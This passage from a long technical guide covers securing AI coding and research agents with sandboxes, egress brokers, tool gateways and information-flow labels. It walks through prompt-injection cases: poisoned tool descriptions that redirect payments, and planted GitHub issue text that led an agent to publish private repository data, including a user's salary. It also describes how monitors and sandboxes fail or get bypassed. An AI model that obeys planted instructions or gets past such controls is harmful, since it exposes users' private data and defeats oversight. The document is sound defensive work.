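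None of these checks covered the details that confine a server most, such as the list of hosts it may contact. About 83% of the generated manifests include network access, so the general permission alone restricts few servers. The host list provides the protection, but a user who approves every host the dialog shows may approve the attacker's too. A developer can put fixed hosts in the manifest in advance, which would at least save the user from judging each one.

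#### The attacks it missed

The researchers ran AgentBound against 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight, including two servers that secretly replaced the address of the service they were supposed to contact. Another server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them. It missed five:

- The time server, whose description redirected payments made through another server.
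- A server for the messaging service WeChat that was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input alters a database query. The server needed the database, so the altered query stayed within its permissions.
- Two servers that injected instructions into the model without using files or the network themselves.
- A server with a flaw in its own logic that involved no system resources.

The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during the tests, when they could already know what each attack would do. The other four servers, including the time and WeChat servers, used manifests generated from their harmless originals. These four are a fairer test of how AgentBound would work in practice, and AgentBound stopped two of them.

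The container added at most about 0.4 seconds to a server's startup time and an average of less than a millisecond to ordinary operations.

AgentBound doesn't compare descriptions. It stopped the weather server whose description changed, but only because the new instructions required access that the server didn't have. The time server's instructions needed no extra access, because the payment server was already allowed to make transfers and the instructions changed only the recipient. If the time server's description had changed after approval, a stored hash would have revealed the change. A gateway rule that fixed the permitted recipients would have blocked the transfer whether or not the description had changed.

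## Data leaks through permitted actions

An agent can leak data by combining calls that its policy permits, even if every tool server is genuine, unchanged and confined. It reads something an outsider isn't allowed to see, then takes an action the outsider can observe, and the content of that action depends on what it read. Each call can satisfy its own rule because neither rule covers how the second call depends on the first.

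In the task for issue 412, the gateway lets the agent read customer 83's plan, settings and app version, and comment on the issue. Suppose customer 83 filed an honest report, and an outsider added a comment telling the agent to post the customer's settings.

| Call | What the gateway checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `get_issue`, number 412 | The agent may read any issue | The planted text enters the context |
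| `get_record`, customer 83, settings | The customer and field are correct | The settings enter the context |
| `add_comment`, number 412 | The issue is correct and the text is short enough | The settings appear on a public page |

Blocking either of the last two calls would stop the leak, but the agent needs the settings to reproduce the bug and the comment to ask the customer for details. To distinguish a leak from a legitimate comment, the gateway would need a record of what the agent had read earlier.

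Logs aren't much help either. Anthropic notes that after such an attack the log shows only a successful, authorized call. An investigator who kept the text of every comment could compare it with the customer records, but by then the data would already be public.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak of this kind through GitHub's official tool server. A user had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could file an issue. The researchers planted instructions in a public issue, and the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

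The NSA mentions malicious or compromised tools in its account of leaks through GitHub's server, but this attack needed neither. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server, because the fault is in how an agent combines the server's functions. By default, the application asked users to approve each call, but Invariant Labs says many choose to allow every call. Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the leak is possible.

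Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped this leak, but it would also block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. The limit wouldn't protect the customer records in the coding-agent example, because they come from a database.

GitHub has since made several changes:

- **Secret scanning.** In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server scans tool-call inputs in public repositories and blocks secrets, unless the user chooses to proceed. According to GitHub's documentation, these are items such as tokens, keys and credentials, so a salary would probably get through.
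- **Removal of hidden text.** In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. An instruction in plain sight remains.
- **Lockdown mode.** This option, announced at the same time, hides content in public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. It would have hidden the planted issue, but an agent that fixes bugs reported by outsiders can't use it.

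Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) reports that when several users shared a server over HTTP, lockdown mode used the first user's credentials to check permissions for all of them, so it could misjudge which content was safe.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names the three things that an attacker needs for this kind of theft:

- access to private data
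- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate outward

GitHub's server provided all three. Users can also assemble the trifecta from separate tools, and then no single vendor can fix it. Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely. He counts even loading an image or showing a link for the user to click as outward communication.

Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, though not every other harm. Planted text can still make an agent delete issues, for example, even if the agent has no private data. The controls in the coding-agent example each reduce one part:

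| Control | Part it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Egress allowlist | Outward communication | Public comments, and small leaks through permitted downloads |
| Account check, as in the Cowork fix | Outward communication | Comments from the company's own account |
| Sandbox around the database server | Outward communication | The server's replies to the agent |
| Ban on `add_comment` | Outward communication | Any other tool whose effects outsiders can see |
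| Credentials held by the broker | Private data | Customer records |
| Limits on `get_record` | Private data | Three fields of customer 83's record |
| Stored hashes of tool definitions | Untrusted content | Issues and comments |
| Lockdown mode | Untrusted content | Text from people who can change the code |

The agent needs some of each part to do its job.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control lets an agent have all three parts but restricts how it combines them. Software outside the model gives each piece of data two labels, carries them through the session and checks them before an outward action. The trust label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have influenced it. The confidentiality label marks data as public or private, or lists the people who may read it.

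When the agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label:

```text
trusted + untrusted  = untrusted
public  + private    = private
readers(x and y)     = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both messages, the only person who may read everything in its context is Alex:

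```text
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the reply could go out automatically.

The session also has a label, which starts as trusted and public. Whenever the model reads a tool result, the software combines the result's label with the session's. The session's label can only become more restrictive, because anything in the model's context might affect what it writes next.

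*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines two rules for checking a tool call. The first permits a call only if nothing untrusted influenced its arguments or the decision to make it. The second permits a call only if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts a call that satisfies either rule.

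With that policy, the coding agent's session changes as follows, provided that the three database fields contain no text an outsider wrote:

| Session label | After reading an outsider's text | After reading a customer record | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Untrusted, public | Trusted, private | Permit |
| Untrusted, public | No change | Untrusted, private | Permit |
| Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | No change | Permit |
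| Untrusted, private | No change | No change | Refuse or ask |

The policy permits a comment from a trusted, private session because no outsider could have prompted it. The model might still post a record by mistake, so a cautious company could require approval for these comments too.

Here is the attack on issue 412 again:

```text
start                    trusted,   public
get_issue, 412       ->  untrusted, public
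get_record, 83       ->  untrusted, private
add_comment, 412     ->  refused
```

The order of the two reads doesn't change the result. The check doesn't have to recognise the planted instructions or the customer's settings, so rewording them doesn't help the attacker. But it would also block a comment that only thanked the customer.

#### Labels in GitHub's tools

A tool server can attach labels to its results. GitHub's server does so if the user turns the feature on, and pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the labels. The server doesn't enforce them. Microsoft reports that GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has an experimental setting that enforces them, but only for some of GitHub's tools. Microsoft has also released a gateway that can label other servers' results, although someone has to write the labeling code and choose or write a policy for each tool.

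Microsoft's article describes issues from private GitHub repositories as trusted, whereas pkg.go.dev documents GitHub's label for lists of issues as untrusted in every repository. The untrusted label is safer, because an employee can paste an outsider's text into a private issue. If that issue were labeled trusted, an agent that read the text could stay in a trusted session and post private data publicly.

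Copilot's agent attaches the session's label to each tool call, which suits MCP now that the protocol has no sessions of its own. But the gateway then relies on the client to report the label correctly. Code in the sandbox could label its own calls trusted and public, which is another reason to let only the agent program connect. Alternatively, the gateway could track each task's label itself.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on repository tasks, also uses labels. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the product's gateway hides content below a chosen level of trust. The gateway tracks private data but doesn't yet stop that data from leaking between repositories. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a rule that accepts writes only from agents with matching confidentiality labels, so this protection may exist but not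 cover every workflow. An administrator can test whether a workflow is covered by having an agent read a made-up private record and try to publish it.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The simple version of this scheme soon becomes restrictive, because the coding agent's session is untrusted once it reads a bug report. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, try to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

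Both build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a planner model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The planner can refer to the quarantined model's results by variable name, so it can have three emails summarised and send the summary to a colleague without reading either the emails or the summary.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, writes its plan as code. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a tool result only if reading it would make the session's label more restrictive, and the planner can still open a hidden result by accepting the more restrictive label.

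Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections planted in the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without the policy checks, it let some through, so hiding the text was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a simple labeled agent.

The loss in task completion looks larger in comparison with an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues cite the CaMeL and FIDES papers together for a loss of up to 30%. They argue that this comparison is unfair because the protected agents had to finish without any approvals, while a real undefended agent would need someone to approve its risky calls. The objection is reasonable for products that ask before acting, but it doesn't apply to a company whose agents already run unattended.

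### Evaluations from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, tested their argument by counting approvals. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
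| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Simple labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Labels can reduce interruptions, although even Prudentia needed help or failed on about 40% of tasks. The AgentDojo results are weaker evidence about security, because no people took part and the researchers assumed that a person would approve harmless calls and stop malicious ones.

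On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attackers diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading any outsider's text. A coding agent has to read a bug report to fix the bug, so it would probably need more approvals.

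AgentDojo may also have become too easy to show what labels add. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer design, ELBA, and reports that every model resisted all 105 attacks under either design, even with the policies turned off. The models or the separation between them must have stopped those attacks.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to make labels less restrictive by estimating which inputs influenced each tool call and dropping the labels of the rest. With a trust rule like the one in FIDES, it let through none of 34 attack calls on AgentDojo, though that result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of about 8%. It kept the labels of almost all, but not all, of the inputs behind attacks, so this approach gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

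FlowSeal, another 2026 system, is designed for cases where the user is the attacker. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which introduces FlowSeal, criticises FIDES for leaving policy enforcement to the model, but in the design Costa and colleagues describe, ordinary software checks every call. It would be fairer to criticise FIDES's scope, since it assumes its user is trustworthy. FIDES also assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy, so separate checks for poisoned tools are still needed.

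### Scanning text instead of tracking its source

A scanner classifies text by its content, regardless of its source. It can check tool results for planted instructions before the model reads them, or check the agent's outgoing text for private data. Anthropic prefers to scan tool results live despite the added delay, and says that a small, fast model is enough.

| | Labels | Scanning tool results | Scanning outgoing content |
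|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at | Where data came from | Whether text resembles an attack | Whether text resembles private data |
| Typical miss | A source with the wrong label | A reworded instruction | A paraphrased or encoded record |
| Typical false alarm | An honest reply after the agent has read private data | A bug report that asks someone to run a script | A fake key in sample code |
| Setup | Labels for every source and rules for every action | A scanner in front of the model | A scanner at each way out |

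GitHub Next calls content filtering a "cat-and-mouse game" because attackers can reword their instructions or split them across fields. Stricter filters also block more harmless text. Kolluri and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed a combination of two model-based defences in 100% of their attacks and 12 other defences about as easily.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results a day, one of which contains an attack. A scanner that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless results would raise about 50 false alarms a day and miss one attack every 20 days on average. Willison considers 95% a failing grade in security for a similar reason.

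*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* notes that pattern matching on outgoing data misses facts derived from a record, and that text-similarity measures fail on short or rearranged outputs. FlowSeal has a language model compare the outgoing text with the protected records. This should catch more paraphrases, but the comparison can also be wrong.

Labels also miss some leaks. FIDES's guarantee covers data that moves directly into an action, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little from its choices, much as an attacker can learn from permitted downloads. Blocking those leaks would require banning almost every visible action after the agent reads anything private.

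The two methods work well together because labels stop a dangerous combination even if the text looks harmless, and an outgoing scan can catch a token that someone mislabeled as public.

### When labels taint the whole session

A common objection to labels is that they soon mark everything as untrusted and private. In a coding session, the agent may read dozens of issues and files, and one private result is enough to restrict every later public comment. If a search returns nine public issues and one private one, GitHub labels the whole list private. The documentation on pkg.go.dev explains that once the items are in the agent's context, the agent can copy any of them anywhere.

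The objection is right about long sessions in which one model reads everything. Companies can reduce the problem in three ways.

#### Separate sessions

One session could handle the public issue without database access, while another could look up the customer and write only to an internal page, so neither would have the full trifecta. A developer would then decide what to copy from the internal page to the public issue.

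This works only if the sessions don't share unlabeled notes. Anthropic warns that instructions planted in an agent's saved memory load again every time the agent starts. Any file that passes between sessions therefore has to keep its labels. *SPA* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that remember earlier requests.

#### Narrow exceptions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification releases selected private data, and endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted.

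FIDES can limit an exception by the type of answer. For example, the quarantined model might read customer 83's record and answer only yes or no when asked whether the app is older than version 4.2. A policy can permit that answer in a public comment because it carries at most one bit. But repeated questions can reveal more, and even one bit can be sensitive, so the company should decide in advance which questions are permitted and limit how often the agent can ask them.

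Endorsement can greatly reduce the number of approvals a user has to give. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, the user endorses an email with ten tasks once, and the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. In GitHub's workflows, a maintainer can endorse an issue or comment with a label or an emoji reaction. A company that uses endorsement should check that a later edit cancels it, because otherwise an outsider could add instructions after the review.

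Endorsing an outsider's text doesn't make customer data public. Prudentia therefore leaves out declassification. It asks for approval of each disclosure because what is appropriate depends on the situation.

#### Approval of the final data

The agent can also prepare the comment and let a person decide whether to post it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes workflows that hold an agent's writes for checks, including a scan for secrets, before they take effect. A company could require human approval at that point, but only for actions that break the label policy.

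The approval request for issue 412 should show the developer the exact comment, a warning that the issue is public and a note that the text may contain data from customer 83's record. The software should produce the warning and the note from the labels, because an attacker could influence any explanation the model writes. After approval, the gateway should send that exact text, and it should ask again if the agent changes it. Approval fatigue is less likely if these requests are rare. A developer can still overlook a customer's setting in a long comment, so the agent should keep the comment short.

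## Choosing and running a design

Where a sandbox, broker, gateway or label runs determines what an attacker must break to get past it. Five documented deployments differ in where they run these controls. Three are Anthropic's: claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The fourth is OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, which *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes. The fifth is Microsoft Foundry's hosted agents, a cloud service for agents that customers build and package as container images.

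| | Agent loop | Code the agent runs | Credentials | Network policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | A container that lasts for one session | None from the user's computer | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Claude Code | The user's computer | The same computer, in a process sandbox if the user turns it on | In the user's files, which the sandbox can read unless a rule blocks it | A proxy on the same computer, outside the sandbox |
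| Claude Cowork | The user's computer, outside the virtual machine | A virtual machine | The computer's keychain; the virtual machine gets a session token | A proxy, with an account check inside the virtual machine |
| Codex at OpenAI | The developer's computer | A process sandbox, except for listed commands | The computer's keychain, for Codex's own logins | A proxy on the same computer, under rules that staff can't override |
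| Foundry hosted agents | A small virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud | The same virtual machine | An identity that belongs to the agent | Microsoft's platform, outside the agent's code |

claude.ai depends on gVisor, an isolation layer between a container and the host's kernel. Anthropic explains that a failure there would threaten its own servers and other customers, not the user's computer. The drawback is that the agent can't work on the user's files where they are.

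Claude Code relies on the user's operating system to confine commands and on the user to judge exceptions. Cowork relies on a hypervisor and relies less on the user's judgment, but it also depends on whoever enables local tool servers, because those servers run outside the virtual machine. Codex at OpenAI relies on the operating system too, and on the administrators who decide which commands may skip the sandbox.

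Foundry's customers trust Microsoft's platform, and they also entrust the agent's identity to everything in its virtual machine. The agent loop and the code it runs share that machine, so a script the agent writes can probably act under the agent's identity. That identity therefore needs narrow permissions.

Anthropic advises matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. Whether anyone is watching matters just as much, since even a developer who reads shell commands fluently cannot oversee an agent that runs unattended overnight.

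### OpenAI's managed network policy

OpenAI's policy for its own staff allows expected destinations, blocks known bad ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In the sample settings, the proxy automatically allows `login.microsoftonline.com` and `*.openai.com` and blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. The explicit block prevents someone from approving the site by mistake in the middle of a task, though it would be redundant under plain default-deny. The policy also limits web search to OpenAI's cache.

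The wildcard `*.openai.com` includes OpenAI's API, where outsiders can also have accounts, as with the API in the Cowork attack. OpenAI ties Codex's own login to the company's workspace, but a script could use a key from someone else's account, and OpenAI doesn't describe checking which account such a request uses.

OpenAI also lets some commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that view GitHub pull requests or read logs from a Kubernetes cluster. These commands can't do much damage directly because they only read, but they can expose the agent to instructions planted in a pull request and passwords in a log, which are two parts of the lethal trifecta.

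### Inside the sandbox, on the host or in the network

A broker inside the sandbox can monitor the agent most closely, but it is also the least protected from it. Cowork's account check runs inside the sandbox, so an agent with root access might be able to change it.

Cloudflare runs its broker on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it (*Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth*, 2026). The broker can identify which sandbox sent a request and add credentials that the sandbox never holds, without sending traffic through a distant proxy. This is probably the best place for the broker on a server, but it is weaker on a laptop, because the user may be able to stop the broker or change its settings, and the company has to keep it updated on every computer.

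A broker in the network avoids that work. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Grid* announced such a product for Azure in November 2026. The product applies rules in Azure's network, so the agent's code doesn't have to change. Network rules can still differ between agents. In Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*, two sandboxes have different identities, and only one can copy a repository from GitHub until a second policy allows the other to do so.

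A network broker usually can't tell which program inside a sandbox made a request, and it never receives messages sent to a local tool server over standard input and output. Inspecting traffic can also interfere with the platform. For one Foundry setup behind Azure Firewall, Microsoft tells customers to allow traffic to its identity service and make sure the firewall doesn't inspect TLS traffic.

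For most companies, a sensible compromise is a host broker that applies the detailed rules, with a simple network firewall beneath it that allows outbound traffic only from the broker.

### One shared broker or one per session

A shared broker takes less work to run and patch, but it has to attribute every request to the right session, and it may hold everybody's credentials. If each session has its own broker with only that session's token, an agent that takes over the broker gains little access beyond what it already had.

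Cloudflare creates a new certificate authority and private key for each sandbox, and an operator can change one sandbox's policy while it runs (*Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, 2026). The sample code permits GitHub and npm during installation and then blocks all web requests, which gives the same two phases as Codex cloud.

Each Foundry project has one data proxy, which carries all its agents' tool calls. Barreto (2026), in *Foundry hosted agent isolation with Microsoft Agent Framework*, distinguishes two easily confused settings. One identifies the user whose data the agent may use, and the other selects the sandbox that holds the code and files. A company that wants to keep users separate needs both, because an application can keep users' identities apart and still put several users in one sandbox, where one user's task might read files another left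 behind.

Separate environments also use up capacity. According to Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking*, Foundry supports at most 50 concurrent agent sessions per subscription in each region, and the smallest network it accepts has room for about 17.

### Separate or combined egress broker and tool gateway

Foundry's hosted agents send their own traffic through the virtual machine's network interface and their tool calls through the data proxy. A company with this arrangement has to control both routes, because a tool policy doesn't restrict a library that opens its own connection.

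A combined product can apply rules for individual MCP tools and for network destinations in one place and keep one log, as Agent Grid is designed to do. Microsoft argues that a separate gateway for every kind of interaction creates too many policies to maintain, while a single gateway can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. That summary is fair, but Microsoft is selling the alternative, a shared layer in the network, which can also fail for everyone at once.

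Separate components are less likely to fail together. InfoQ (2026) describes Microsoft's toolkit for Azure sandboxes, which checks tools before code runs and checks destinations at the sandbox's network boundary. If the tool check wrongly permits a call to an unlisted host, the proxy still blocks it. Separation also keeps the egress broker small, because it doesn't have to parse tool calls or hold the tracker's token. The drawback is that someone has to keep a second policy consistent with the first. This extra work is probably worthwhile if an agent has access to private data.

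### A fixed allowlist or approval for unfamiliar destinations

A fixed allowlist leaves no approver for an attacker to persuade, but it blocks legitimate work when the list is incomplete. Having a person approve unlisted requests lets that work continue but brings back approval fatigue.

OpenAI reduces approval prompts with an automatic reviewer, a second agent that reads the planned action and recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run, according to OpenAI's documentation. Blocking the action is right in that case, but the reviewer is still a model, and the context it reads may contain the attacker's text.

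An agent that runs unattended should have a fixed list of allowed destinations. When a user is present, asking them for approval can work if requests are rare and each covers one destination for one task. The user's approval shouldn't change the permanent policy. Some destinations, such as public upload sites, should stay blocked whatever the user or reviewer decides.

### When the broker fails or comes under attack

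A broker that decrypts traffic, holds tokens and decides what gets out is an attractive target. It should run on a dedicated machine or under a dedicated account, accept connections only from its own sandboxes, and have its own limits on where it can connect. Not everyone who operates it needs to be able to change its policy. In a test of Foundry described in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, Wiggers (2026) created an operator account that could only switch one of the agent's permissions on or off, stop the agent and read its traces.

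If the broker is down, the agent should lose its outside access. Some products instead keep running with less protection. GitLab runs its coding agent in a sandbox built on Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the library that had the empty-allowlist flaw. By default, if the sandbox can't start, the task runs without it, and the job log shows a warning that few people are likely to read. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make such tasks fail instead. Even then, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects with custom container images, because those images may supply their own version of the sandbox program. Users of Cursor, another coding agent, reported a similar fallback in *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*.

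Refusing to run also has a downside, because the resulting outage puts pressure on administrators to turn the sandbox off. On 3 June 2026, new GitLab projects with the default settings couldn't start agent tasks, because the sandbox's proxy didn't support a kind of connection that a recent change had begun to use. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) notes that custom setups still worked. A spare broker with the same policy, tested in advance, gives administrators a better option than turning the sandbox off.

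When a Foundry network runs out of addresses, the data proxy returns server errors and new sessions fail. Microsoft doesn't alert the customer beforehand.

The broker should also return the reason a request failed. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes agents that wasted time retrying blocked tool servers, while users couldn't tell real errors from expected refusals. When policy blocks a request, the error message should say so and say that retrying won't help. If the connection fails partway through a change, such as posting a comment, the agent should check whether the change went through before retrying.

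#### Stopping an agent

Withdrawing an agent's permissions may not stop it at once. In a single run, Wiggers removed an agent's permission to read stored files and then tried a read every ten seconds. Six more reads succeeded before access ended after 60 seconds. Microsoft documents delays of up to ten minutes for such a change, so this delay is expected behavior.

Wiggers recommends putting a stop control in the request path. In his design, a gateway in front of the model checks a list of disabled agents and refuses requests from any agent on it. This would stop the agent's next call to the model, but not a script already reading files. A company therefore needs the same control at the egress broker and the tool gateway.

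### From audit to enforcement

Administrators rarely know every destination an agent needs. Foundry's egress policy has an Audit mode for finding these destinations and an Enforced mode for blocking disallowed connections. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) explains both modes with an invoice-checking agent that needs only a finance service and a vendor service. As of September 2026, the feature was a preview that Microsoft did not intend for production use.

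The administrator lists the two exact hostnames, sets the default action to Deny and attaches the policy in Audit mode. The agent then runs in a test environment while the administrator observes its calls. After any corrections, the administrator switches to Enforced mode and tries one permitted destination and one that the policy should block.

The settings are easy to misread. The relevant part of the sample looks like this:

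```json
"mode": "Blocking",
"egressPolicy": {
  "mode": "Audit",
  "defaultAction": "Deny",
  "rules": [ ... ]
}
```

Traffic can still leave the network when Foundry's settings say "Blocking" and "Deny". "Blocking" belongs to the wider policy around the network rules, and in Audit mode the denied calls still go through. Deny also doesn't cover the platform's own connections, which Foundry permits separately.

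An audit period should use test data and credentials of no value, since nothing stops a leak during that time. It also has to include rare jobs. A two-week audit may miss a tax service that the agent contacts only at the end of each quarter.

#### Reviewing what the audit found

*Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends building the allowlist from traffic observed during an audit, which finds dependencies people forget. But the log may also include connections the agent shouldn't be allowed to make. If the agent followed planted instructions during the audit, the attacker's server is in the log, and automatically converting the log would add that server to the allowlist.

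Here is how a reviewer might deal with an invented log from the coding agent:

| Observed traffic | Decision |
|---|---|
| The installer downloaded 140 files from the package registry | Permit these files once someone has checked the packages |
| The registry redirected one download to another host | Permit that exact file, or copy it to the registry |
| The test program sent usage statistics to its developer | Leave it out, because the tests work without it |
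| A shell command contacted the issue tracker directly | Leave it out, because the gateway should carry these calls |
| A Python script uploaded data to an unknown host | Investigate before enforcing anything |

How often a destination is contacted is a poor guide to whether to allow it, because malicious software can contact its owner every minute and an essential service may be contacted only once. Scanning the code for domain names has much the same weakness. AgentShield, a small open-source scanner, generates a policy this way, and its *Egress Policy* describes the result as a starting point for review.

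Once a policy is in effect, AI Agent Assembly, another small project, can replay the recorded requests against a proposed new policy to show what it would block. A replay tests only the policy's decisions, so the company still has to run the boundary tests on the live system after the new policy takes effect. A policy change takes a few seconds to apply in Azure's sandboxes, according to Microsoft's *Control egress*.

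### Owners, exceptions and expiry

In GitLab, group owners set the baseline policy, and projects can extend it in a file in their repository. GitLab reads the file only from the main branch, so a project can require someone to approve each change. This approval is especially important because GitLab warns that the same file can contain setup commands, which run outside the sandbox with the access token of whoever starts the task. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore affect every later user. The agent should never be able to approve a change to its own policy.

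Each exception needs an owner who can explain it and a date on which it ends. An entry could record these along with the rule:

```yaml
host: docs.vendor.example
methods: [GET]
reason: Read the manual for the new payment library
owner: payments team
approved_by: security team
expires: 2026-12-01
```

The broker itself should enforce the expiry date and close any connection still open. Warning the owner a week earlier makes a necessary service less likely to stop suddenly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that Microsoft has announced permissions that shrink or expire as an agent's task changes or ends.

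Vendors build in some exceptions. GitLab's sandbox always permits connections to `host.docker.internal`, the usual name for the machine that runs the containers, so a company that uses the sandbox should find out what other services listen on that machine.

### Logs without secrets

The broker's logs should record which user, agent and program made a request, where it went, which tool and rule were involved, and what the broker decided. An investigator can learn all of this without the credentials or the full message, so the logs should omit them. The broker should also remove the part of each logged web address after the question mark, where programs often put personal data, and treat tool arguments with similar care.

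Codex redacts prompts from its logs by default, but it logs a snippet of each tool result. For the coding agent, that snippet could be part of a customer record. OpenAI turns on prompt logging for its own staff because investigators often need the original request to understand what an agent did. Logging prompts is reasonable if they go to a separate store that few people can read and are deleted after a short time.

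OpenAI also uses an AI agent to examine Codex's logs when a security alert arrives. The logs can contain text from outsiders, so planted instructions could reach this second agent. Its findings go to human staff, which limits the harm, but the agent should not be able to change policy or dismiss an alert by itself.

Isolation can remove other records, such as those from endpoint security software, which can't inspect Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A broker outside the virtual machine can report network requests as they happen, but it can't report that the agent has deleted half the files in a shared folder. A monitor inside the virtual machine could report the deletion, as long as the agent didn't gain enough access to turn it off.

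### A design for the coding agent

The coding agent runs unattended, so the design uses a fixed allowlist. The agent needs both private data and untrusted text, so the design separates the egress broker from the tool gateway.

| Part | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Its own sandbox on a company server | The model API and the tool gateway, through the egress broker |
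| Code the agent writes | A new virtual machine for each task | Approved package files during setup, then nothing |
| Egress broker | The same server, outside both sandboxes, one for each task | The model API, the package registry and the tool gateway |
| Tool gateway | A separate machine | The issue tracker and the database server |
| Database server | Its own sandbox beside the gateway | The customer database |

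Keeping the loop apart from the code prevents scripts the agent writes from calling the model API or the gateway. The virtual machine contains no credentials. The egress broker checks that requests to the model API use the company's account, and the gateway holds a tracker token that can only read and comment on issues.

When a developer assigns issue 412, the company's software gives the gateway the issue and customer numbers. The setup phase installs the libraries, and the broker then disconnects the virtual machine from the network, so scripts the agent writes can't send data out. The gateway applies the task's rules to each tool call. Once the agent has read both the issue and a customer's settings, the gateway holds any comment until the developer has seen its exact text. If the broker or the gateway stops working, the task pauses.

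A developer can still approve a comment that reveals too much, and the company that runs the model receives whatever the agent reads. The gateway remains the most valuable target. InfoQ (2026) adds that, unlike ordinary software, an agent can reason about how to exploit the services it is allowed to use.

The design offers the least protection for the agent's main output, which is code. Planted instructions or a malicious library could lead the agent to write a bug fix with a hidden weakness, and that fix will later run in the company's product, where none of these limits apply. The developer has to review the agent's code as carefully as a stranger's. A company that can't implement the whole design should give up the agent's access to customer records before it gives up the broker.

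### A variant for a research agent

If the company also wants an agent to compare competitors' products, the agent has to follow links to sites that nobody can list in advance. The broker then has to permit any public website, so the protection must come from something other than a list of allowed sites.

This agent gets a separate virtual machine with no customer data, internal documents or logins, and no connection to the tool gateway. It starts with cached search and fetches live pages only when the cache isn't enough. The broker refuses private addresses and every method except GET. A sample rule from Cloudflare blocks the other methods in a few lines and logs each refusal. The design still denies other methods and access to internal systems by default, but it now allows public destinations by default.

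The broker can limit leaks through the addresses of GET requests by permitting only exact addresses that appeared in search results or on pages the agent has already fetched. But an attacker's page could contain 1,000 links, one for each company the agent might be investigating, and instructions to follow the right one. A single click would tell the attacker which company it is. If the research question is secret, for example because it concerns a planned takeover, live browsing isn't suitable.

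The agent's report should be plain text, because loading an image could send data from the reader's computer. The report also keeps its untrusted label. If the coding agent later reads the report, it should treat the text like a bug report from an outsider.

A website may deliberately mislead the agent and make its report wrong, so a person has to check important claims against other sources. The agent's requests may also harm outsiders. A badly built site may delete something in response to a GET request, and an attacker's page could direct the agent to an address that exploits a flaw in another server. A low rate limit and a working stop control reduce the damage, but the broker can't reliably tell these requests from ordinary reading.
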